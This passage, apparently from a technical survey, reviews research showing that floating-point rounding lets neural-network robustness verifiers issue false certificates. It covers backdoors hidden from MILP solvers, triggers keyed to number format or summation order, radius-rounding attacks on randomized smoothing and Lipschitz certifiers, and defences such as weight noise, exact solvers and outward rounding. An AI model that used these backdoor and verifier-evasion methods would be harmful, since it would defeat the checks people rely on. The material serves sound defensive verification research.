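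The change left test accuracy at 98.11%. MIPVerify, running with Gurobi, also gave the same robustness result as before, finding counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and certifying the rest. In fact, every image has a counterexample in the altered network, because brightening one pixel by slightly more than 0.05, which is well within the radius, changes the prediction. The certificates for 95.62% of the test set were therefore all false.

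These false certificates are more serious than those in Jia and Rinard's main attack, which relied on specially dimmed images and changes too small to store in an ordinary image file. Here the test images are unmodified, and changing one pixel's brightness by 13/255 is enough. However, the attacker has to supply the network, as in Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN.

Ordinary adversarial testing did better than the complete verifier. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, found counterexamples for more than 30% of the images. A second attack, which starts from random images, succeeded on more than 90%. Zombori and colleagues hid the backdoor from both attacks by requiring a pattern of dark and bright pixels in a 3-by-3 corner patch. The success rates then fell below 3%, the same as for the original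 network.

### Slightly changing the weights

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest adding random noise of magnitude at most ε|w| to each weight w before verification, with ε as small as 10^-9. This barely changes the output of an ordinary network, but the attack needs two enormous numbers to cancel exactly. With weights of 2^54, the noise typically leaves a difference in the tens of millions, which is far larger than the 1 that the attack depends on.

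The difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is negative, C is always 0 and the backdoor is permanently off. If it is positive, the backdoor still works, but C is now large and positive when the switch is on, so rounding can no longer hide it from the solver.

Adding the noise, with ε at 10^-6 or 10^-9, left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and did not change MIPVerify's verdict on any test image. On the small networks, including those with weights spread over many layers, Gurobi found the true behaviour whenever the noise had left that behaviour intact.

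The results for the MNIST backdoor were less complete. For each of three noise levels, Zombori and colleagues chose one noisy copy in which the switch still worked.

| Noise level ε | Test images for which MIPVerify revealed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 75.85% |
| 10^-6 | 91.03% |
| 10^-9 | 98.3% |

Even in the best result, 1.7% of the images received false certificates. It is also unclear whether less noise works better, because only one network was tested per noise level. Certifying and deploying the same noisy copy would fix the cases in which the noise turns the backdoor off, but not these remaining errors.

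Zombori and colleagues present the noise as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible. The noise makes one kind of exact cancellation unlikely but does not bound the solver's error, so a certificate for the noisy network still depends on the solver being right.

### Which verifiers missed the network

The 2021 experiments included quick trials of other verifiers. In 2025, Szász and colleagues retested the backdoored MNIST network on the first 100 test images. Every image has a counterexample, so any certificate is false.

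| Verifier | How it works | Result on the MNIST backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Interval limits, then MILP | False certificates in 2021 and 2025 |
| RefinePoly | DeepPoly, then MILP | False certificates in 2021 (33 of 980 images) and 2025 |
| RefineZono | DeepZ, then MILP | Stopped with a Gurobi error in 2025 |
| MN-BaB | Branch and bound | False certificates in 2025 |
| Neurify | Symbolic intervals and linear programs | False certificates for all 1,000 images in 2021 |
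| nnenum | Geometric sets | False certificates for 180 of 980 images in 2021 |
| DeepPoly and DeepZ | Bound propagation | No false certificates in 2025 |
| β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, in float64 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | No false certificates in 2025 |

The Neurify result may partly reflect a fault in its code, since infinite and undefined values appeared among its limits.

RefinePoly first runs DeepPoly and builds a MILP only for images that DeepPoly cannot certify. DeepPoly correctly certified no images on this network, so RefinePoly's false certificates must come from the stage that uses the solver.

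Bound propagation succeeds because it keeps the 1 that decides the result. In the small network, B can be anything from 0 to 1. If the verifier adds the bias last, as the program does, the upper limit for the total in C is 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 = 1. If it adds the bias earlier but rounds upper limits up, 10^17 + 1 becomes 10^17 + 16 and the final limit is 16. Either way the limit is positive, so the verifier cannot rule out the first class and issues no certificate, even if it never finds the counterexample.

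Szász and colleagues conclude that the network misleads only verifiers that use some form of optimization. That fits the MILP-based tools but doesn't fully explain the other results. β-CROWN passed, although it optimizes its bounds by gradient descent and ignores rounding errors. It may have passed only because the usual order of addition cancels the large terms first. MN-BaB failed, even though it adds a small safety constant in some calculations. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a verifier handles rounding properly. All the verifiers in the 2025 test missed at least one of the other networks that Szász and colleagues built.

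### Conservative and exact solvers

Tightening the tolerances is not a reliable fix. Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* says such changes generally don't help with numerical problems, and its *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says the company cannot prove mathematically that the solution to a problem with integer variables is optimal.

Another option is to make the solver prove its answer. Gurobi's manual gives the example of the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^-10. They contradict each other, but the solver can accept x = 0 because it violates the second by less than the tolerance. Adding the two constraints gives 10^-10 ≤ 0, which is false and so proves that no solution exists. By Farkas's lemma, every set of linear constraints without a solution has a proof like this. If each constraint is written as "expression ≤ number", some weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights,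 reduces to a false statement about numbers.

A fast floating-point solver can look for the weights, and a small separate program can check the sum with exact fractions. When a MILP has switches, the proof must include such a sum for each group of switch settings that the solver discards. If the solver wrongly reported that the small network has no counterexample, the check would fail, because x = 0.25 satisfies all the constraints for one setting of the switches, so no valid sum can rule out that setting.

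*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker of this kind for the verifier Marabou, the first for neural networks to come with a certificate of its own correctness. Gokavarapu proposes attaching similar proofs to every limit a verifier tightens, which would expose a false upper limit for C. He gives worked examples but no measurements on real networks.

A conservative solver works mostly in floating point but rounds every bound in the safe direction. When Jia and Rinard wrote *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, conservative and exact MILP solvers existed, but they performed poorly and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

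General-purpose tools have since improved. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release of the open-source solver SCIP with an exact mode. This mode reads the problem as exact fractions, which suits neural networks because every stored weight is a fraction. To save time, it uses safely rounded floating-point bounds for most of the search and solves linear programs exactly only when those bounds fail or at selected points. It can also write a proof of the search for an independent program to check, but the proof doesn't cover the initial simplification of the problem.

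Exact solving is still much slower. On a standard collection of optimization problems, with a two-hour limit and three runs per problem, SCIP's exact mode finished 161 runs and ordinary SCIP finished 342. Across runs that at least one version finished, the exact mode took about 11 times as long. Much of this gap comes from features that the exact mode doesn't yet support, because it took 2.6 times as long as a floating-point version limited to the same features. These were not verification problems, so the slowdown for neural networks could be quite different.

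Checkable proofs also protect against errors unrelated to rounding, which exact arithmetic alone would not prevent. Troxell and colleagues found a bug in one verifier. When a property could fail in several ways, the verifier sometimes returned only the result of its last check, so it could certify the property after finding a counterexample. The developers have fixed the bug.

An exact solver would detect this backdoor because the program adds the bias last and so computes C exactly. It would miss a backdoor that depends on the program itself rounding away the 1. Zombori and colleagues raise the same objection to running the verifier in higher precision than the network.

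## Backdoors triggered by number format and summation order

The 2021 backdoor worked because a solver miscalculated the network's output while the program computed it correctly. Szász and colleagues instead built networks for which a verifier can correctly bound the real-arithmetic scores, but the deployed program returns a different class because it uses another number format or adds in another order. Based on tests and proofs about interval arithmetic, they conclude that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of has execution soundness.

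### When an interval contains the program's result

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) uses the float64 sum 2^53 + 1 + 1 to show when interval arithmetic works and when it fails. Like 2^24 + 1 in float32, 2^53 + 1 is a tie that rounds down, so a program that starts with the large number loses both ones, while a program that adds the ones first keeps them.

| Order of addition | Program's result | Verifier's interval, rounded outward |
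|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

In both rows the interval contains the result of a program that adds in the same order, and this is true for sums of any length. Suppose the program has computed two partial sums, a and b, and the verifier's intervals contain them. The exact value of a + b is at least the sum of the lower limits. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's rounded a + b is at least that sum of lower limits rounded to nearest, which is at least the same sum rounded down. The upper limits work the same way. Each stored number lies in its own interval at the start, so repeating the argument for every addition shows that the last interval contains the program's final result.

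This argument also holds for multiplication by a weight and for ReLU, so it extends from one sum to a whole network as long as nothing overflows.

The argument doesn't need outward rounding if the verifier and the program use the same number format and summation order. A verifier that rounds its interval limits to nearest and adds the large number first gets an interval containing only 2^53. The program also returns 2^53, although the exact answer is 2^53 + 2. Such a verifier would have execution soundness for this program but not real-arithmetic soundness.

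Outward rounding makes a verifier's result less dependent on the number format. A verifier that rounds outward in float32 also covers a float64 program that adds in the same order, because its bounds are also float64 numbers and rounding to float64 cannot move a result outside them. It also covers processors that multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. A float64 verifier doesn't cover a float32 program, because the program can round where the verifier doesn't.

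### When the order is unknown

Now suppose the verifier adds the ones first and the program starts with 2^53. The verifier's interval contains only 2^53 + 2, but the program returns 2^53. This result is outside the interval even though the interval is correct for real arithmetic and the program follows the floating-point standard at every step. Interval arithmetic therefore does not in general guarantee execution soundness when the summation order is unknown or can change from run to run.

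In this example, the verifier would have been sound if it had started with the large number, because the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 contains the result of every order. For longer sums there may be no obvious choice. Counting a + b and b + a as the same, three numbers can be grouped in 3 ways, four in 15 and ten in 34,459,425. For a unit that adds 784 products, the number of groupings has more than 2,000 digits.

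*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes the summation order in its definition of a floating-point network, as a list of pairs to add in sequence. Under this definition, the same weights with two different summation orders are two different networks, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

To know exactly what a program might return, a verifier would need the lowest and highest results over all summation orders. Szász and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The huge number of orders does not prove NP-hardness, since a computer can sort a long list quickly even though the list has a huge number of possible arrangements.

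*Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* proves that, for sums with both positive and negative terms, it is NP-hard to find the order with the smallest worst-case error. A verifier has a related but different problem, which is to find the order that produces the largest error. The theorem therefore makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't imply it.

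Searching for damaging orders is easier than ruling them out. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) describes a gradient-based method that learns orders under which a classifier makes mistakes, assuming that the hardware could use any order. It also reports that the varying order of additions on GPUs can change the class of an unchanged input, mainly near the boundary between two classes. Standard tests that ignore such effects can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. Such a search can refute a certificate, but a damaging order may still exist if the search finds none.

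Szász and colleagues argue that execution soundness is computationally much harder than real-arithmetic soundness. This seems right if a verifier must find the exact range of possible results, but a certificate doesn't require the exact range. The standard worst-case bound on rounding errors holds for every summation order and needs only one pass through the numbers. For 2^53 + 1 + 1 in float64, it allows an error of just over 2, enough to cover both possible results.

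Murray uses a bound of this type for the sums in a network and checks each input in milliseconds. This still requires knowing the number format, and the bound may be so loose that the verifier certifies very little. But the conjecture, even if true, doesn't rule out fast verifiers with execution soundness.

### How one neuron can detect its environment

A neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right returns 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, so its output distinguishes the two formats. Other powers of two distinguish other formats. With 2^11, for example, the result is 0 in float16 and 1 in float32.

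To detect the summation order, a neuron needs a sum whose result depends on that order even when the number format is fixed. In Szász's example, subtracting 2^53 from the sum leaves 0 if the program started with the large number and 2 if it added the ones first.

Szász and colleagues built one network triggered by the number format and three triggered by the summation order, each harder for verifiers than the one before. Shorter sums than theirs can show how the difficulty increases. Suppose a float32 program adds the first and third terms, adds the second and fourth, and then adds the two totals. Processors that add several numbers at once work similarly. The verifier adds from left to right.

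| Terms, in the order stored | Exact sum | Program, two running totals | Verifier, rounding to nearest | Verifier, rounding outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24, 0, 1, −2^24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 2^24, 1, 1, −2^24 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 2^24, −2^24, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | exactly 2 |

Suppose a backdoor turns on when the neuron returns the program's result. In the first row, either verifier would detect the danger, because both include 0 among the possible values. The round-to-nearest-even verifier makes the same error as the program.

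In the second row, the program's first running total loses a 1 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. The second total keeps its 1 because 1 − 2^24 can be stored exactly. The program therefore returns 1. The verifier that rounds to nearest loses both 1s and misses the trigger, but the verifier that rounds outward still includes it.

The third row has the same four numbers as the second and the program returns the same result, but the large terms are now next to each other. They cancel at the verifier's first step and no later step needs rounding, so outward rounding has no effect. Only a verifier that models the two running totals, or allows for every summation order, would include the program's result in its bounds.

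An attacker can also choose a sum that gives an unexpected result only when its terms are added in an unusual order. Even a verifier that tried all the common orders would miss it. But ordinary programs would rarely use that order either, so the backdoor might never turn on.

### From 98.11% to 0.11% accuracy

Szász and colleagues attached their detectors to a classifier for handwritten digits. If the detector's output indicates the chosen environment, later layers change the predicted class; otherwise, the original scores determine the class. Unlike the 2021 backdoor, which needed a particular pixel or pattern, these need no change to the image.

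They ran the networks in PyTorch and in Flux, a machine learning library for Julia, on CPUs and GPUs and with different batch sizes (the number of images processed together). Depending on the environment, a network with the same weights classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so the backdoor was redirecting almost every correct answer. The 11 images classified correctly at 0.11% accuracy are presumably ones that the original classifier got wrong and the backdoor happened to correct.

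Batch size can change a model's output because a library may choose a different matrix routine for a different number of images, and each routine can split the sums differently. A company that tests a model on batches of images but processes customers' images one at a time could therefore get different answers, even on the same machine with the same software and number format.

In the earlier attacks, the deployed network classified the original image correctly, and an attacker had to find a counterexample nearby. Here the network misclassifies the original image itself. If the backdoor changes the prediction from 3 to 4 throughout a region, the deployed prediction may even be stable there, but the certificate is still false because it guarantees that the class remains 3.

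This also makes the backdoor easy to find by measuring accuracy in the environment where the model will run. The test takes little effort and needs no verifier, but it has to use the same library, hardware, number format and batch size, and has to be repeated whenever one of them changes.

A subtler attack could pass that test. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary image classifiers so that the class assigned to a chosen image depended on which model of GPU ran the classifier, while overall accuracy barely changed. A few steps of further training on clean data removed nearly all of these backdoors.

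### What the verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues tested the eight verifiers they had run on the 2021 network. Every configuration missed the format-triggered backdoor and the hardest of the three order-triggered ones. Even DeepPoly and DeepZ, which had issued no false certificates for the 2021 network, missed both.

A verifier that works in float64 misses the format trigger because it computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 exactly. Switching the verifier to float32 does not fully solve this, because the verifier may cancel the large terms first and again get exactly 1.

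None of the environments that Szász and colleagues tested triggered the backdoor in the hardest order-triggered network, so they did not show its certificates to be false for any program they ran. The network does show that the verifiers don't cover every possible summation order, which they would have to do if the order were unknown. This result doesn't establish whether any real library adds in the order that triggers the backdoor. The two easier order-triggered networks are stronger evidence of a practical danger, because ordinary software did trigger their backdoors.

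Murray describes ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, as sound for floating-point execution, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about deployment. A verifier can correctly account for rounding in one format and still be wrong about a program that runs in a less precise one. The description "floating-point sound" is therefore incomplete unless it names the formats and summation orders covered.

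### How far the threat extends

All of these attacks require control of the weights, so they do not show that rounding makes certificates false for normally trained networks. The attacker must also know or guess some difference between the verification and deployment environments.

Szász and colleagues offer no remedy. Adding random noise to the weights, as Zombori and colleagues did, might help, since these detectors also depend on large numbers cancelling exactly. With enough noise, the backdoor would usually be on everywhere or off everywhere, and an ordinary accuracy test could show which.

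The noisy copy used for verification also has to be the one deployed, because the fault appears in the running program. The smallest noise level in the 2021 experiments, one part in a billion, would have no effect on weights stored in float32, because it is far below that format's unit roundoff and each weight would round back to its old value.

An attacker can also exploit rounding without a detector. Murray added a large constant to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel in real arithmetic, apart from a small effect on which ReLU units are active, but the large values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the worst affected network, a search using ordinary pixel values and a standard radius found counterexamples for 7.9% of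 the images that a real-arithmetic certifier had approved.

Murray's certifier, which adds a bound on the program's rounding errors, certified no images on these altered networks. This is useful because a network whose rounding errors could outweigh its scores should not receive a certificate. The same should happen with the order detectors. For the last sum in the table above, the worst-case bound allows an error of about 6, so the verifier would have to consider values from about −4 to 8 and could not rule out the trigger. This holds whichever order the program uses.

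The bound covers unknown summation orders but not every difference between environments. Murray leaves specialised hardware routines, operations that combine several steps, and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, and cites Szász and colleagues on the danger of assuming the wrong arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the program itself.

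*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) addresses the same problem with JET, a GPU solver that rounds its intervals outward. JET splits the input region into smaller boxes and discards each box once the intervals prove that it contains no counterexample. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch does not let programs choose the rounding direction on a GPU. The verifier PyRAT uses PyTorch on GPUs, so its GPU version lacks the protection against rounding errors that its CPU version has.

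Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine small benchmark problems without backdoors. They turned off the preliminary attacks that many verifiers run to find easy counterexamples, so that the results would depend only on the verification methods. αβ-CROWN wrongly certified two problems on the CPU and one of them on the GPU. PyRAT's GPU version wrongly certified both. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding, but the experiment doesn't exclude other software faults.

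JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine problems within five minutes, both with counterexamples rather than certificates. PyRAT's CPU version solved just one, which it certified correctly. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time it spends switching between rounding directions. JET's outward rounding is designed to enclose the real-arithmetic result. Under the conditions that Szász and colleagues prove, this enclosure would extend to a deployed program's result only if JET added terms in the same order as that program.

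## False certificates from certified radii

Some certifiers calculate how far an input can move before its class could change, rather than searching a region for counterexamples. This distance is the certified radius. Jia and Rinard had to dim an image until its certificate only just held. A certifier that reports the largest radius it can prove creates a similar situation for every input, because the edge of the region lies as close to a class boundary as the method allows. Rounding can then make the certificate false, either because the certifier overstates the radius or because the model, run in floating point, changes its answer within a radius that is correct in exact arithmetic.

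### A radius that rounds up

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b and predicts one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. The score changes fastest in the direction of the weights w, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The distance from x to the class boundary is therefore

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

In real arithmetic this radius is exact, since every closer input has the same class as x and some inputs just beyond it have a different class. Any overestimate of R would therefore include some of those inputs.

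Suppose a program keeps three significant decimal digits and a classifier with one feature computes 9.5 − 9x. At x = 0 the score is 9.5, and the radius is 9.5/9 = 1.0555…, which the program rounds to 1.06. The certificate then covers x = 1.06, where the score is 9.5 − 9.54 = −0.04 and the class is different.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this error into an attack. They start at x and move straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. They then try many slight variations of this perturbation, randomly leaving each component unchanged or replacing it with one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. The attack succeeds if a perturbation changes the class and its length is at most the computed radius.

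Computing the perturbation's length also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. The weaker test uses the length computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may be slightly too small. The stricter test uses interval arithmetic to get an upper limit on the true length, and only passing this test proves that the counterexample lies inside the certified region.

Jin and colleagues first attacked linear classifiers with random weights and inputs, testing 10,000 for each number of features up to 100. Under the weaker test, the success rate levelled off at about 50% in both float32 and float64. They attribute this to the direction of rounding, which makes the computed radius too large about half the time. Under the stricter test, the rate was about 5%.

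They also trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. In one example the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), and a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed the classification from 1 to 0. The weaker test found counterexamples for 44 of the 45 classifiers, but the stricter test found them for only 11, and for at most about three images in 2,000.

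### Choosing the radius to suit the counterexample

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues reversed the procedure. They first found a counterexample, then ran a verifier to try to certify a radius equal to the counterexample's distance from the original image. Any certificate would be false if the measured distance was accurate.

To find the counterexample, the attack zeroed the outgoing weights of inactive units and merged the layers into one linear function, which is exact until a unit switches on or off. The difference between two classes' weights in this function gives the best direction in which to move the image. The attack moved the image in steps of 10^-5, recalculating the direction each time, until the program's prediction changed.

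| Model and certifier | Cases attacked | Success, computed distance | Success, upper limit on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact radius | 10,000 per number of features | about 50% | about 5% |
| MNIST linear classifiers, exact radius | about 2,000 images per pair of digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2,078 images | 2.6% | not tested |
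| Network with 100 hidden units and positive weights, MILP | 8,406 images | 60.76% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units and ordinary weights, MILP | 9,671 images | 15.83% | not tested |

Jin and colleagues consider this attack stronger than Jia and Rinard's because it uses unmodified test images. But they choose a different radius for each image, so their result doesn't show that 15.83% of certificates at a standard radius are false. Because the upper limits are missing, some of the counterexamples could also lie just outside the certified radius. As with Jia and Rinard's counterexamples, the decisive error may have come from the MILP solver.

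Like Jia and Rinard, Jin and colleagues reject subtracting a small constant from the radius. They constructed linear classifiers, with up to 1,000 features, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. The radii were above 10^16, so the relative error was tiny, but subtracting 0.1 would not have covered it.

They recommend calculating the radius with outward-rounded intervals and reporting the lower bound. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the reported radius doesn't exceed a radius that is sound in real arithmetic, so the deployed program can still round a score very close to zero to the wrong side.

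### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier F more stable by adding noise to its input. The program makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs F on each copy and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if F returns this class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, the smoothed class stays the same within a distance of

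σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, the radius is about 1.16. The program can only estimate p from samples, so it uses a statistical lower limit, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed MNIST classifiers and reported success rates of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this result and doubted that rounding was the cause. The attack judged each candidate by a majority vote over a limited number of noisy copies, so a nearly tied vote could go the wrong way by chance. It also tried 1,000 candidates per image, so there were many opportunities for such an error. Jin and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. At all four noise levels, the success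 rate fell when they increased the number of copies from 100 to 10,000, and the highest rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79%.

Voráček and Hein then constructed a much clearer failure. Their classifier takes a single number x and returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255,

and 0 otherwise. In real arithmetic it always returns 1, so every certificate for class 1 is true. In floating point, the result depends on which digits the subtraction rounds away.

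A noisy copy of a is the rounded sum of a and another number, so subtracting a and adding it back almost always restores the copy. A noisy copy of 0 is the noise itself, which is often small and has finer digits than x − a can represent. The classifier therefore returned 1 for practically all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although 0 is only 0.82 away and belongs to the other class.

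The proof of the radius formula relies on noisy copies of nearby inputs overlapping heavily, so that samples around one input carry information about the other. Rounding can destroy this overlap in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Voráček and Hein show that, for a typical image, half of these values can be changed by at most 2/255 each so that, at every changed position, at least 1% of the changed image's noisy values could not have come from the original. The chance that a noisy copy of the changed image could also have come from the original is then at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^-7. A classifier that checks for these impossible values can tell the two images apart almost every time.

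They used this to build a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Smoothing certified the correct class for every image at a radius of 3, but each image had a counterexample within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary one and use it only near a known test set. The product would then earn excellent certificates and otherwise behave normally. Like the backdoors in the previous section, this attack requires control of the model.

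### Removing rounding from the noise

Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure never adds noise in floating point. It works with whole-number pixel values and defines the smoothed classifier to round each noisy value to a whole number before running F. This leaves finitely many possible rounded values, whose probabilities are areas under the normal curve.

The program calculates the boundaries between these values in advance, precisely enough to place each one correctly among the 64-bit integers. To draw a noise value, it picks a random 64-bit integer and looks up the interval that contains it. If the integer falls exactly on a boundary, the program counts the whole sample against the class it is trying to certify. The program adds the noise to the pixel as a whole number, which involves no rounding.

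This also deals with rounding inside the network. The radius formula holds for any classifier F, even a discontinuous one, so F can be the floating-point program itself. The program's answers must not depend on earlier inputs, and the deployed program must be the same one that was certified.

The correction adds almost no time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and an ImageNet image took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65. Drawing new noise for each image raised these times to 31.7 and 129 seconds. Each certificate is still valid with reused noise, but the certificates no longer fail independently.

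In the one-number example, the correction reduced the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample at 0. For ordinary classifiers, the corrected and standard procedures gave nearly identical results. For one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, 60.0% of images were certified at a radius of 0.5 with the correction and 60.2% without it. Voráček and Hein found no evidence that ordinary smoothed classifiers were receiving badly wrong certificates, but the correction takes so little extra computation that there is little reason to omit it.

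Their algorithm still ends by calculating σΦ⁻¹(p), without bounding the rounding error in this step. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) does not claim that its certificates are sound in floating-point arithmetic, and cites Voráček and Hein on the problem. It keeps the raw sample counts from its experiments, so anyone can recompute the radii with a validated routine for Φ⁻¹.

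### A certifier that calculates exactly

Voráček and Hein expected rounding to cause much less trouble for certifiers based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the margin between the predicted class and another class has the constant L, then moving the input by at most ε lowers the margin by at most Lε. The certifier therefore checks, for every other class, that

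margin at x > L × ε.

With a margin of 2 and L = 5, the check certifies a radius of 0.3 but not 0.4. For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖ and the check gives the same radius as the earlier formula.

For a ReLU network, L is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor except the last is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the most that multiplying by the matrix can scale up the distance between two inputs. The ReLU step never increases this distance. The last layer's factor is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The product is usually too large because few pairs of inputs are stretched by the maximum amount in every layer, but an overestimate is safe.

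An L that is too small can produce false certificates. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson could underestimate L. They built a network whose weights were about 10^-38, close to the smallest normal float32 number. Rounding made its computed Lipschitz constant 0, so the certifier approved every output at every radius. The certifier also had two faults unrelated to rounding. It approved any output in which all the scores were equal, and a coding error made it underestimate L when a layer's weights were small. Tobler and colleagues exploited the coding error by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next. The certifier reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58,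 but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

The earlier method for computing spectral norms, power iteration, also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can give an unsafe result even without rounding error. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and for a 128-by-128 matrix it is at most √128, or about 11.3, times as large.

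Each iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After n iterations, the program calculates the Frobenius norm and takes the square root n times, which shrinks the overestimate. With 11 iterations, the factor of 11.3 shrinks to its 2,048th root, about 1.001. The program shortens the numbers after each iteration to keep them manageable and adds a bound on the resulting error.

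Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier does all its calculations with exact fractions. On an MNIST network with a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the earlier, unverified certifier. On a CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.141, it certified 46.12%, 0.30 percentage points less than the unverified certifier. Calculating the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but this happens only once per network. Each output then took about 8 milliseconds to check.

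Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that the proof still describes a network that computes in real arithmetic. The check uses scores from a float32 program, so rounding can affect both the margin at x and the class of another input in the region.

### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

Murray, who had worked on the verified certifier, later found counterexamples to its certificates on the same MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. Like Jia and Rinard's search, Murray's closes in on the class boundary, but it also adjusts the radius. Once it finds an input that rounding puts on the other side of the boundary, it moves the certified input as far away as the check still allows.

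It produced 30 counterexamples for each network in each of float16, float32 and float64. In float32, the radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, at least 70,000 times smaller than the standard radii for these networks. A region that small contains at most one image with ordinary pixel values. Murray rechecked the distances and certificates with exact fractions, so the errors in measuring distance that complicate Jin and colleagues' results do not affect these counterexamples.

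These counterexamples show that the slack in the check does not always absorb rounding error, which had been an open question. The slack arises because the check usually overstates how fast the margin can fall. It shrinks with the radius while the rounding error does not, so the rounding error can exceed it when the radius is small.

Suppose the margin falls at a rate s between x and another input at distance ε, while the certifier assumes a faster rate L. If the check succeeds, the slack at the other input is at least (L − s)ε. Let E be the total rounding error in the program's margins at the two inputs. Rounding can change the class only if E exceeds this slack. With L = 5, s = 2 and E = 10^-6, that requires a radius below about 3 × 10^-7. At a radius of 0.3, the slack is 0.9, which is 900,000 times the error. For a linear classifier, s can equal L, which leaves no slack at any radius.

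This fits the search described earlier, in which Murray found no counterexamples at the standard radii for the three normally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but the result supports Voráček and Hein's expectation that rounding would rarely matter for ordinary Lipschitz-based certificates.

The slack protects much less if someone enlarges the rounding error without changing L. The cancelling biases described in the previous section work so well because a bias adds the same amount for every input, so it doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a hidden unit with a bias that large loses almost all the detail in its output, and cancelling the biases in the last layer doesn't restore that detail.

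| Network | Bias added to each unit in the last hidden layer | Gap between float32 numbers of that size | Certified test images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 0.0625 | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 0.25 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 0.25 | 370 |

The 24 MNIST images are about 0.25% of the 9,549 that the certifier had approved. All the counterexamples in the table are at the standard radii and use ordinary pixel values. To find them, Murray ran a gradient-based attack from each certified image, rounded every candidate to the pixel values of an image file and tested it on the float32 program. The true number of false certificates could be higher, because this search is incomplete too.

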